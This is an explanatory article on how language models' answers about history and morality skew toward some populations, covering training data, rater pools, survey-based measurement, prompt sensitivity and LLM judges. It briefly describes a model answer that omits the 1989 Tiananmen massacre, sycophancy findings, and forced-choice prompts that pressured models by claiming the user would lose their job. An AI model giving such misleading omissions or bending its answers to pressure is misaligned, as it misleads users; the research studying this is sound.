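# Demographic and Cultural Bias in Language Model Answers about History and Morality

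## What counts as bias in an answer about history or morality

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. People use them to look up history and think through moral questions, and the answers tend to resemble the views of some populations more than others. Researchers usually call this a bias. They have looked for it with opinion surveys, moral dilemmas, history questions in several languages and experiments on model training.

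An answer can be biased without containing anything false. In the Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) gives the example of a user who asks for the story of Tiananmen Square. One possible answer describes the square as a famous place in the heart of Beijing, mentions the founding of the People's Republic in 1949, lists the monuments and calls the square a symbol of unity and pride. Every checkable statement in it is true, but it leaves out the protests of 1989 and the massacre that ended them, which the user almost certainly wanted to know about. OpenAI classes the answer as a violation of the spec.

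For a moral question such as "Should euthanasia be legal?", the Model Spec asks for the relevant laws, social norms and cultural perspectives, without a stance. An answer that includes all of these can still favor one side. It may open with a patient in unbearable pain, or with a disabled person who fears pressure to die. It may use the phrase "assisted dying" or the word "killing". It may give four paragraphs to Dutch law and one line to Catholic or Islamic teaching. An answer can also add a verdict to what is presented as information. In another of the Model Spec's examples of a bad answer, the user asks only what a jirga is and whether people still use them. The answer explains that a jirga is a council of elders in Afghanistan and Pakistan, then adds that modern courts should probably replace it.

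### Where a viewpoint can enter

Training starts with pretraining, in which the developer gathers a very large collection of text and adjusts the model until it predicts the next piece of that text well. The resulting base model continues a document rather than answering a question. If it is given the first half of a sentence about the British Empire, it finishes the sentence with the kind of thing people usually wrote.

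English was the language of 49.5% of websites in August 2026, according to W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026). *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues, 2026) reports that English made up over 93% of the training text for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. One figure counts websites and the other counts words, and they come from different years, but a gap that wide suggests that collection and filtering added to the web's existing lean toward English. Common Crawl, whose archive of web pages was a main source for GPT-3, says English is overrepresented in its data and has asked speakers of other languages to help correct this.

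Most developers say little about their training text, but the Allen Institute for AI published the text it used at every stage of training its Olmo 3 family of models. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe a pretraining mix of about six trillion tokens (word pieces). They kept only the English documents from a crawl of 238 million PDFs that started from academic sites, and they used only the English and Simple English editions of Wikipedia. To set the balance of topics in the web text, they trained many small models on different mixes and used the results to predict which mix would do best on their tests. This greatly increased the share of science, mathematics and software. Although none of these choices is specifically about history or morals, all of them affect whose account of the past appears most often. The text for a shorter "midtraining" stage that follows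 includes reasoning written by other companies' models, including Google's Gemini, so one developer's bias could pass into another's model.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model trains on example questions paired with answers it should imitate. Whoever writes those answers directly influences how the assistant talks about colonialism or divorce. People once wrote most of them, but for Olmo 3, as for many current models, a good part came from other models.

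After SFT, developers use preference optimization or reinforcement learning, and many use both. In preference optimization, a human or machine rater compares answers to the same question, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the assistant directly on these comparisons. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first fits a separate "reward model" to the ratings, then trains the assistant to score well on it, often with an algorithm called PPO. Olmo 3's training ends with reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer, and on general chat, where there is often no way to check it. Raters have much more influence on what the assistant writes about euthanasia than programs that check mathematics, which have little.

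The best-documented raters worked on an older model, InstructGPT, the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI built it with a team of about 40 contractors. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) reports that 52.6% of them were Southeast Asian and 31.6% were white. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of developers' practices, reports that three quarters were under 35 and about 90% had a degree. The survey found no demographic information about raters for GPT-4 or the work that followed it.

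The model's answers don't directly reveal the views of those 40 people, though. OpenAI's researchers wrote the rating instructions and settled edge cases in a shared chat room. When screening applicants, they counted it against anyone who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes raters who extend the designers' judgement, raters who supply evidence about the world, and raters who have authority to decide. It puts InstructGPT's raters in the first group. OpenAI's researchers had conceded as much, writing that "we are aligning to our preferences". Some ratings may not express anybody's preferences. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) dropped the most inconsistent raters from their data, and the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

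The developer's rules affect all of post-training because they define what a good answer is. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, the model takes no stance on euthanasia but must call slavery and genocide wrong. In its published guidance, Anthropic asks its Claude models to use neutral terms instead of politically loaded ones and to give several perspectives where empirical or moral consensus is lacking, which means someone has to decide where it is lacking. Ferrara (2023), in *Should ChatGPT be Biased?*, also lists product design as a way bias can enter, since a company that builds mainly for one group of customers may unintentionally reinforce that group's outlook.

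### Biased compared with what

Ferrara defines bias in a language model as systematic misrepresentation, misattribution or factual distortion that favors certain groups or ideas. This definition works for questions with a factual answer, but it helps little with moral questions such as euthanasia. Johnson and colleagues treat bias as a standpoint that can be identified but not removed, like the position from which a photograph was taken. For both history and morality, bias can be defined as *skew*, a consistent departure of a model's answers from a stated *reference*, meaning whatever one compares the answers with. One odd answer is not a skew, and a claim of skew has no definite meaning unless it names the reference.

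Demographic bias is skew towards or against groups within a society, such as the old, the religious, women, graduates or the voters of one party. Cultural bias is skew towards the values, or the accounts of the past, that are common in some countries, regions or language communities. In an example of cultural bias from 2021, Johnson and colleagues asked GPT-3 to summarize a text on Australia's firearms policy, and the summary presented the policy as a threat to liberty. Either kind of bias can make the other harder to notice. For example, a model's answers may look American when compared with Nigerian answers, but look like those of young secular graduates when compared with answers from a full sample of Americans.

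The same answers can look biased or unbiased depending on the reference population, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a model, asked many times whether divorce is acceptable, answers yes 60% of the time. Country A has 50 million people, of whom 80% would say yes. Country B has 200 million, of whom 40% would. The model is 20 points too strict compared with A and 20 points too permissive compared with B. It has no skew compared with the average of the two countries, which is also 60%. But it is 12 points too permissive compared with their combined population, where B counts for four times as much as A and the figure is 48%.

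*Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026) compared Google's PaLM, a model from 2022, with the World Values Survey, a repeated survey of moral, religious and political attitudes in many countries. On a question about having homosexual neighbors, the model's answers were closest to those of Russia and Vietnam and furthest from those of the Netherlands. An auditor would have correctly reported a large cultural bias when comparing the model with the Netherlands and a small one when comparing it with Russia.

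A national population is a sensible reference for a product that serves one country, though an average can hide the fact that a model's answers favor one half of a divided public. The world population has drawbacks as a reference for a product sold everywhere, even if it sounds fairer. It gives the largest countries most of the weight, and hardly anyone's society resembles the world average. Surveys record what people think rather than what is right, so a survey of slaveholding societies in 1800 would have been a poor moral reference.

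The consensus of historians is the obvious candidate for a standard by which to judge bias in answers about history. It is a strong standard for dates, documents and whether an event took place. It is weaker on causes and blame, where historians disagree, and the consensus that is easiest to find in English may differ from the one a reader would find in Turkish or Korean.

Comparing a model's answers to the same question in two languages can reveal bias without relying on an outside authority. If the Chinese and English answers about a border war name different aggressors, at least one of them is wrong. The comparison does not show which one, and it misses any bias that is the same in every language.

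The remaining option is to measure bias against a declared norm of neutrality, as OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) does. Its test has about 500 questions on 100 topics, each phrased in five ways from "liberal charged" to "conservative charged". Another model grades the answers from 0 to 1 on five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. Even OpenAI's own reference answers, written to illustrate objectivity, do not score zero. The topics come from American party platforms and culturally salient issues, and the initial test is in US English, so a good score is weak evidence about questions that divide Indians or Nigerians. Governments can also declare norms. Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) mentions a July 2025 US executive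 order against "woke" AI in government, and notes that it was unclear how companies could comply.

Judging an answer by a declared norm can also give the opposite result from judging it by a survey. An assistant that declines to take sides on euthanasia meets OpenAI's norm, but it resembles almost no population, since most people surveyed on the question have a view.

### Own answer, estimate and role-play

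Studies often fail to distinguish three kinds of answer that a model can give on the same topic. It can give its own answer to a question such as "Is abortion ever justifiable?" It can estimate what others think, as when asked "What share of Poles say that abortion is never justifiable?" This is a factual question that a survey can settle. It can also answer as someone else, such as a 60-year-old woman from Kraków, when the prompt asks it to.

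A model's own answers, its estimates of a group's opinions, and its portrayals of group members can each be accurate or biased independently of the others. A model might estimate Polish opinion accurately and still give an answer of its own that few Poles would give. It might also estimate the average well but play every Pole as a caricature. The Model Spec deliberately allows such differences. When asked whether it believes in affirmative action, the assistant may reply that it has no opinion, but if a developer has told it to answer as an opponent, it should say no and argue against the policy. It should also write an argument that Stalin was a good leader if a user requests one. Neither argument is evidence of what the model would say without those instructions.

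Even a model's own answer can be hard to interpret. When a user insists that the assistant pick a side, one acceptable reply under the Model Spec is to flip an imaginary coin and announce the result. A researcher who records only the final "yes" could mistake the coin flip for the model's view.

### Why history and morality need different tests

Many questions about history have factually correct answers. Troops killed protesters in Beijing in June 1989, and an answer that denies this is false whatever one's politics. Sources alone can't settle other questions, such as whether to call the event a "massacre" or an "incident", which leaders are to blame and how much, and how prominently an answer should mention it. A history answer can therefore fail by getting facts wrong, by omitting them, or by presenting one contested interpretation as the only one. Researchers can check facts against sources,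 but to judge omissions and interpretations they must choose a standard of comparison and defend that choice.

Judging bias in a moral answer requires choosing a reference from the start. People almost universally agree on some points, and developers rely on that agreement when they tell models to condemn genocide. Beyond those points, there is no agreed set of correct answers to judge a model against. Anthropic calls the underlying philosophical questions unresolved and gives Claude a conditional aim. If a true, universal ethics exists, Claude should be good by that standard. If not, it should be good by whatever consensus humanity's moral traditions would grow into, or, if there is no such consensus, by the ideals in Anthropic's own document. The company admits that this intention is "not fully neutral", and it is hard to see how any such instruction could be.

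### Whether neutrality is possible

In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue that neutrality itself rests on values such as tolerance and civility, which not everyone shares. In their view, the midpoint between left and right is also a political position, and saying nothing favors whichever side is already stronger. No one could confirm that an answer was neutral, because its effects are uncertain and the intentions behind it are hidden. They also argue on technical grounds that the people who select the training text and rate the answers have views of their own, and that a model whose output varies from run to run can be balanced on average and still lean in the one reply a user sees.

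The political philosopher John Rawls distinguished neutrality of procedure, of aim and of effect. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) recounts his conclusion that the three cannot all be achieved at once, and that neutrality of effect is impossible even on its own. OpenAI concedes part of this in its rules, which state that refusing to discuss a polarizing event "implicitly endorses the status quo narrative".

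Fisher and colleagues nevertheless think developers can approximate neutrality. They adopt the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", and they list partial substitutes. A model can refuse, avoid answering directly, set out all the reasonable views, or give a slanted answer and label it as such. Each option has drawbacks. Refusing can keep a minority group from getting information about its own rights. Setting out all the views makes answers long, requires someone to decide which views are reasonable, and can make a weak claim seem as credible as a strong one.

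Language models have reason to try to be neutral because people have a right to make up their own minds, reasonable people disagree, and the public expects similar neutrality from universities and news organizations. Reasons against it include that many users prefer a model that shares their opinions, and that sources on different sides of a question may not be equally reliable.

The impossibility argument seems right that there is no neutral point from which to measure slant, but that does not make all answers equally slanted. For a reader who wants to know what happened at Tiananmen, an answer that omits 1989 is worse than one that includes it. Even without a neutral point, we can judge answers on accuracy and on even-handedness, in the modest sense of treating like cases alike. For example, we can check whether a model gives a conservative and a liberal the same facts, or applies one standard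 of evidence to the crimes of two empires.

Identifying bias requires judging which cases are alike, which again raises the dispute over what reference to use. Under the Model Spec, each view should get attention in proportion to its acceptance and its evidential support. Evidence can often settle those proportions for a question about the past. For euthanasia, they depend mostly on acceptance, and would differ depending on whether it was measured among Dutch doctors, American voters or the world's population.

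## How the skew is measured and how stable the measurements are

After choosing a reference population, a researcher needs questions that both the model and that population have answered. For moral topics, these usually come from questionnaires written for people. The researcher then has to get answers from the model and measure how far they are from each population's answers. Small choices at each step can change the result, sometimes by more than the differences between countries that the study was meant to detect.

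### Two questionnaires

The World Values Survey (WVS) began in 1981, and its seventh wave, from 2017 to 2022, has about 95,000 usable respondents. One item asks how important family is to the respondent, from 1 (very important) to 4 (not at all important). For moral questions, researchers often use a block of 19 items on whether acts such as divorce, abortion and taking a bribe can be justified, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). In *EvalMORAAL*, Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri (2025) used all 19 items for 55 countries. They counted "don't know" and refusals as the midpoint of the scale, so a country with many such responses looks more moderate than it would if they were left out.

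The Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ), which the psychologist Jesse Graham and colleagues published in 2011, is a psychological test rather than a population survey. One item asks how relevant it is, when judging right and wrong, whether someone suffered emotionally. Answers range from 0 (not at all relevant) to 5 (extremely relevant). A scoring key averages the items into five scores, for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. A researcher can use these scores to describe a model's moral profile without population data, but would need such data to call the profile skewed.

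Some survey questions don't suit a model, which has no family or income. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) changed "your life" to "human life" and dropped questions about income, health and personal experience, which left 143 World Values Survey (WVS) questions. These changes make refusals less likely, but they also mean that the model answered slightly different questions from the human respondents, who were asked about their own lives.

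### Three ways to read an answer

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, so a researcher can show it a question with options A to D and read off the probability of each letter. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) did this in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* with 1,498 questions from American opinion polls. They kept only the probabilities of the listed answers, excluded refusals, and rescaled the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. A single query then gives a full distribution of answers, which they could compare with a population's.

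The rescaling can mislead when the model tends not to choose an option. If an assistant would begin its reply with "As an AI" 95% of the time, the measurement describes only the other 5%. *From Retrieval to Weights* (2026), which summarizes earlier experiments, reports that the most probable letter often differs from the answer the model goes on to write. In those experiments, written answers changed less when the options were reordered. Companies that sell access to their models also rarely reveal the probabilities.

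A second way is to ask the same question many times, with the model's usual randomness switched on, and count the answers. Libovický found that the average distance from a population took about 100 samples to stabilize, and that comparing whole distributions took several hundred. Most earlier studies had used between 1 and 10 samples. Some studies switch the randomness off, so that the model always writes the most probable next piece of text ("greedy decoding"). This gives one answer but doesn't show how often the model would have given a different one.

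Researchers can also let the model reason before it answers. Mohammadi and colleagues scored 20 models both by the probabilities they gave to sentences of the form "In this country, divorce is always justifiable" and by a number each model wrote after brief reasoning. The written numbers matched the surveys better for every model, raising the correlation with WVS data by 0.098 on average. Both methods measure the model's estimate of a country's opinion, though, rather than the model's own answer.

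The third way is to let the model write freely and have people, or a second model, rate the stance of the text. This is closest to how people use assistants. Having people read thousands of answers is slow and expensive, so a second model usually rates them, and the results also depend on that model's judgement.

### The opinion alignment score

To compare a model's answers with a population's, Santurkar and colleagues defined an opinion alignment score, which *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) still describes in the same form. For each question it is

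1 − W / (N − 1)

and the overall score is the average over all questions. N is the number of ordered options. W is the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions of answers. If the answers are piles of earth standing on the options, W is the least work needed to reshape one set of piles into the other, counting how much earth moves and how many steps it travels. The largest possible W is N − 1, when everyone is at one end of the scale and the model is at the other, so the score runs from 0 to 1.

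The distance accounts for the order of the options. If everybody answers "a great deal", a model that answers "a fair amount" is closer to them than one that answers "not at all". Measures that treat the options as unrelated categories, such as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, would give the two models the same score.

Suppose a question has four options. In country A, 40% of people choose option 1, 30% option 2, 20% option 3 and 10% option 4. In country B, the percentages are 10, 20, 30 and 40. The model always picks option 2. To match country A, 40% of its answers must move one step down, 20% one step up and 10% two steps up, so W is 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.8. To match country B, 10% must move one step down, 30% one step up and 40% two steps up, so W is 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.2. The table also includes a second model that picks at random and, for comparison, country B's own people.

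| Who answers | Mean answer | W to A | Score with A | W to B | Score with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that always picks option 2 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.73 | 1.2 | 0.60 |
| Model that picks at random | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| People of country B | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.67 | 0 | 1.00 |

The mean answer in country A is also 2.0, so comparing only averages would show a perfect match between A and the first model, even though 70% of people in A gave answers that the model never gives. The whole distance of 0.8 comes from the lack of spread in the model's answers.

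The Wasserstein distance catches this, but random guessing can score well on it. The model that picks at random scores higher with both countries than the model that gets A's average exactly right, and a model that guesses will seem to represent any population whose answers are fairly evenly spread. The scores also fall in a narrow range, so real differences may appear as gaps of only a few hundredths. Two countries with mirror-image opinions still score 0.67 with each other, and when Santurkar and colleagues compared nine models with five American groups, from very conservative to very liberal, every score fell between 0.66 and 0.82.

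Real models' answers often vary too little. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and converted the answers into scores on ten basic values. They did the same for the WVS respondents. For 11 of the 21 models they list in detail, the answers varied less than those of any national group. But about 92% of the gap between models and people (measured as a squared distance) came from differences in their averages, so the lack of variation does not account for the skew. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found a related problem when models answered on behalf of different countries. The answers for all the countries were close together near the middle of the scale, which makes models seem to understand any country that really is in the middle.

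The results depend on the measure. When Libovický scored the same answers by squared difference from the population's average and by KL divergence, the two sets of scores correlated at only 0.47. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) gives equal weight to the Wasserstein distance and a measure that ignores the order of the answer options, because the options in some poll questions don't form a scale.

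### One model, several results

Libovický's main experiment varied how models answered the same questions. Four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters took the WVS questions in English, German and Czech. They gave a bare number or reasoned first, using either greedy decoding or sampling. On the squared-difference measure, where 0 is a perfect match, Americans and Britons are 0.009 apart and Germans and Iranians are 0.069 apart. With sampling, a Mistral model that reasoned first was 0.022 from the Americans, about as close as Western countries are to each other. Switching the same model and prompt to greedy decoding raised the distance to 0.188, almost three times the distance between Germans and Iranians.

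The models in that experiment are small, but larger ones have had similar trouble. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 180 questions with survey data from 15 countries. They reversed the direction of the answer scale, or asked for the text of an option instead of its number. The resulting shifts were often larger than the standard deviation between the countries' own answers, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is a problem for the whole field because national averages lie close together on most questions, so even a modest effect of formatting can exceed the differences between countries.

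Another, indirect test had the models compare job applicants' cover letters. GPT-4o had rewritten each letter in two versions with opposite cultural tones, such as individualist and collectivist. Asking the models for reasons before they gave a rating shifted their preference between long-term and short-term outlooks by 0.77 on a scale from −1 to 1, but hardly changed their attitudes to hierarchy. Changing the number of points on the rating scale never had an effect above 0.09. So some design choices matter much more than others, and it is hard to guess in advance which.

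In another test, Khan and colleagues grouped 65 countries using some of six standard cultural dimensions and checked whether the groups matched those formed using all six. With one or two dimensions, the match was close to chance for both human and model data. A model that resembles Swedes on individualism may therefore not resemble them on the other dimensions.

#### Option order

Option order was already a problem in some of the first survey studies. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, gave 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a large census survey, and read the option probabilities. The models favoured whichever answer was labelled A. Averaged over different option orders, the base models' probabilities were about the same for every answer. Even GPT-4, the closest match to people, was nearer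 to the census than to random choice on only 6 of the 25 questions.

A model has no true answer to questions about the respondent's sex or whether they gave birth in the past year, so random answers to them are not so strange. But Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the same pattern on opinion surveys, including the WVS. The groups that seemed best represented were those whose answers were most evenly spread, as with the random model in the table above. Some early findings about whom models resemble may therefore reflect how evenly the groups' answers were spread more than anything about the models.

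Recent tests give different results on how much more stable models' answers have become. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (Kamal, Patwary and colleagues, 2026) measured consistency as the share of prompt variants on which a model gave its most common answer. On value and opinion questions, including WVS items, consistency was 0.888 when the instruction was paraphrased and only 0.328 when the options were reordered. On a four-option question, a model that always chose the first option would score 0.25 if each answer appeared in each position equally often. The paper lists the model families (Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen) but not their sizes or versions, so it is unclear how well the figures describe the strongest current models.

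In *AuAu* (2026), a test for authoritarian leanings, reversing the options changed the average score by only 0.03, and models' scores in the two orders correlated at 0.93 for multiple-choice answers and 0.73 for open ones. This contradicts Kamal and colleagues less directly than it seems to, because an average can stay the same while individual answers move in both directions. Order effects were also mostly small in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), but GPT-5 mini favored the last option by up to 23.3 percentage points in yes-or-no questions and the first by 15.8 points when it restated its view openly. A correction based on one format would therefore have increased the bias in the other.

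#### Forced choices and free text

Forced choices are also a worry. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) examined the Political Compass Test, whose 62 statements allow four levels of agreement and no neutral answer. Of 12 earlier studies that had given the test to models, 10 pressed the model to choose. Without that pressure, all ten models tested in the paper often failed to pick an option, and even the most compliant failed about a quarter of the time. The models usually explained that an AI has no opinions, and they often argued both sides. Some of the prompts that forced an answer claimed that the user would otherwise lose their job.

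When Röttger and colleagues forced models to choose an option, the answers were unstable. GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 statements across ten near-identical wordings, such as asking for the model's "view" instead of its "thoughts". When asked for a short opinion piece instead, GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 statements, and a Mistral model did so on 23. Neither ever switched the other way. This looks like a bias towards agreement in the multiple-choice format, which will look like a political view whenever a test's statements are unevenly worded. Leaving out the neutral option can also create a preference that the model doesn't otherwise express, as it did when GPT-4o had to rank lives by nationality.

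### Whether the answers fit together

People's answers to different questions are related. Someone who wants religion to play a larger part in society is more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. A model could match a country's average on both questions and still connect them in a way that nobody there does.

Libovický tested this by treating each run of the whole questionnaire as one respondent. He calculated how strongly the answers to each pair of questions correlated across runs, then compared this table of correlations with the one for real respondents. The tables of any two countries differed by between 0.64 and 0.95, while the models' tables differed from people's by roughly 1.1 to 2.1. Mistral's best setup, which came close to the American averages, was at 1.62, and its answers were much more strongly correlated than people's. It gave the typical American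 answer to each question but did not reproduce the mixture of answers that Americans give. Llama 3 matched the averages less closely but had a more human pattern of correlations, at 1.29. The stronger correlations may come partly from the design, since each run was one long conversation in which the model could see its earlier answers.

Questionnaire answers also may not predict what a model writes for ordinary users. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi et al., 2025) compared eight open models' answers on two versions of a values questionnaire with the probabilities the models gave to various replies to 104 real requests for advice or opinion. People had already linked these replies to particular values. The two questionnaires ranked a model's values similarly, with an average correlation of 0.74, but the correlation between the questionnaires and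 the replies was about 0.3. People's questionnaire answers did predict which replies they would identify with, so the lower correlation in models was not simply due to the replies measuring something else.

Song and colleagues suggest that an item about helping others makes it obvious which answer sounds good, so a model trained to be agreeable gives that answer every time. When they rewrote the items to hide what the items tested, the models became less consistent. Their method is also limited, because it scores replies that someone else wrote rather than what the model would have written. Still, a questionnaire result alone is weak evidence of the advice a model will give a user about a divorce.

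### What researchers do about it

One way to handle unstable answers is to average over many wordings and orders. This works better than repeating a single prompt, because repetition cannot remove an error that the prompt itself causes. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis in which going from 1 to 20 repeats raised a measure of reliability only from 0.347 to 0.365. The new wordings need checking, however. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote a survey question without being given its answer options, misread the question, and produced five versions that the options did not fit. The fix was to give it the options, then ask a model whether they still made sense for each new version.

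Averaging a model's answers across different wordings of a question can produce a position that the model never gave. If one wording produces "always justifiable" and another "never justifiable", the average is a moderate position, so the spread between wordings is a finding as well.

Another defense is that the broad direction of a lean is stable even when its size is not. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) justifies using the Political Compass on the grounds that models lean the same way across many political tests, but it limits its own claims to the Compass. Röttger and colleagues' results partly support this defense, since GPT-3.5 and Mistral each stayed in the same quarter of the compass under all ten wordings. Similarly, Didenko and colleagues tested 20 models on a set of two-way dilemmas and found that the ranking of the models held across topics, roles, languages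 and sampling settings, while the scores moved by more than 20% of the scale. A stable ranking helps someone choose between two models, but it helps less in judging whether a model is closer to Kenyans or to Danes, because that depends on the score.

Researchers can also replace the questionnaire with the kinds of questions users really ask, as Röttger and colleagues recommend and as *AuAu* does in part, with a large set of realistic prompts. This avoids the artificial format but leaves no human survey answers for comparison. Thousands of Nigerians have told the WVS whether divorce is justifiable, but no comparable sample has written replies to a stranger asking whether to leave her husband. Studies of natural questions therefore tend to compare models with each other, or one model's answers across languages or users. Someone also has to judge what each free-text answer says.

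### How far to trust a model as judge

Model judges do well on simple tasks. Röttger and colleagues had GPT-4 decide whether an answer agreed with a statement, disagreed or did neither. It matched human labels on 99 to 100% of 200 answers, though the judging was easy because the prompts had told the models to take a clear stance. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), three people and three models rated the stance of 200 answers. The people's ratings correlated with each other at 0.77 on average, and the models' ratings at 0.79. Agreement among models is weaker evidence than agreement with people, because the models may share a bias.

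Model judges can agree closely overall but much less on a particular topic. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) used two model judges, whose stance scores correlated at 0.92 over 16,076 answers but at only 0.40 on gun control. Both judges were also among the six systems under test. An answer counted towards the stance results only if both judges gave it the same label, so either could in effect exclude a competitor's answer by labelling it differently.

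Judging bias is harder than judging stance. For *Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of answers about international conflicts, 20 people reviewed a model's bias ratings and corrected those they disagreed with. On the corrected ratings, two model judges agreed with the people at a kappa of only 0.33 and 0.38, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. These figures probably understate how well the model judges do in general, because they cover only cases on which an earlier model judge had failed. The ratings that people left unchanged overstate agreement, because people saw the model's rating before giving their own.

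For research on cultural bias, the most serious weakness of LLM judges is that their verdicts can change with the language. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measures how well a judge's verdicts on the same material agree across languages, treating each language as a separate rater. A review, *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), reports an average kappa of about 0.3 for such tests, and low agreement with people in Bengali and Odia. In *When Languages Disagree* (2026), one judge's kappa ranged from 0.20 to 0.55 across six sets of questions. If a study finds that a model's Bengali answers are more one-sided than its English ones, the difference could therefore come from the answers or from the judge, and only human ratings in both languages can separate the two.

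### What a sound measurement reports

Didenko and colleagues reviewed 14 earlier instruments for measuring models' values and found that only three came with reliability statistics. A usable report has to give the exact model version, since Zhang and colleagues found that successive releases in the same family had different value profiles. It should also specify the reference population, the year of its survey, and whether the model gave its own answer, estimated other people's answers or played a character. Readers also need the full prompt, the answer options and their order, the number of samples, and how often the model refused or chose a neutral answer.

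A report should give the whole distribution of answers, not just the mean. It should also include the score a random answerer would get and the distance between real populations on the same questions, which make the result much easier to interpret. The report should show how much the results vary across wordings, option orders and answer formats alongside the skew, because a skew smaller than that variation has not been shown to exist. If a model rated the answers, the report should state how well its ratings agreed with those of people who rated independently, separately for each language and topic. Khan and colleagues add that researchers should register their design in advance, because there are so many defensible setups that it is easy to find one that gives the expected answer.

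Claims that meet these conditions will be narrower than "this model has Western values". Here is an example with invented numbers: "In English, across 20 wordings and both option orders, this version rated divorce 1.5 points more justifiable on the ten-point WVS scale than Nigerians did in 2018, and changing the wording moved the result by up to 0.4 points."

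## Which countries and social groups the moral answers resemble

Most comparisons between models and national populations word each question only one way, and several cover only one company's models. They still broadly agree that models' own answers to moral questions tend to be closest to those of people in rich Western countries, and that models estimate opinion in those countries more accurately than elsewhere.

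### The closest countries

*Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023) treated an OpenAI GPT model as one more country in the World Values Survey. The researchers collected 1,000 answers to each question from the model, roughly the size of a national sample, and compared them with the answers of 94,278 people in 65 countries. Across 262 variables, the model's answers were closest to those from the United States and Uruguay, followed by a group of countries that included Canada, Britain, Australia, Germany and the Netherlands. They were furthest from those of countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan.

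Atari and colleagues then calculated how strongly each country's average answers correlated with the model's. For 49 of the countries, they also had a published measure of cultural distance from the United States, and this distance correlated at −0.70 with the country's similarity to the model. The more a country differed culturally from the United States, the less the model's answers tended to resemble those of its people. The researchers describe the model as "WEIRD", psychologists' acronym for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies. Psychologists have drawn most of their research subjects from these societies, although their people are unusual by world standards.

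The resemblance followed wealth at least as closely as it followed American culture, correlating at 0.85 with both the UN's Human Development Index and (log) income per head. It is also only relative, since a model can be much closer to Americans than to Ethiopians without being very like Americans. When Atari and colleagues broke the answers down into statistical components, the model was an outlier from all the human populations on two of the first 20. The 262 variables cover happiness, trust and politics as well as morals, so the result is about attitudes in general.

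Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern with a different method. In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, they compared five OpenAI models' own answers (GPT-3 to GPT-4o) with nationally representative surveys. EurekAlert!'s *ChatGPT cultural values map* places the models among 107 countries and territories on two axes. One runs from traditional to secular values. The other runs from "survival" values, which put economic and physical security first, to "self-expression" values such as tolerance and personal freedom. All five models resembled the English-speaking countries and Protestant Europe. Two axes leave out a lot, though. Khan and colleagues' test with six cultural dimensions showed that a match on one or two reveals little about the rest.

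Resembling rich Western countries can have merits as well as drawbacks. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025) compared five models, including Alibaba's Qwen, and found that GPT-3.5 was the closest to WEIRD populations. The match came largely from questions about personal morality, social trust, immigration and diversity, and the paper notes that the answers often fit with human rights and progressive ideals. A developer who moved a model's answers towards the world average would move them away from some of those ideals, and would have to decide whether that was an improvement.

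### Which moral topics converge

An average over many questions can hide errors in opposite directions. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, therefore looked at 13 acts separately, including tax evasion, abortion and suicide. They asked GPT-4o-mini for its own answer to the World Values Survey question on whether each act can be justified, and compared its answers with data from that survey and its European counterpart.

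The researchers asked the model each question ten times in every language that interviewers had used in a given country, then weighted the answers by each language's share of the interviews. Nigeria's score, for example, is weighted 55% English, 28% Hausa, 14% Yoruba and 3% Igbo. The answers changed with the language, but the languages that produced similar answers mostly did not belong to the same families. The model's answers were closest to those of the local population in English-speaking and Western European countries.

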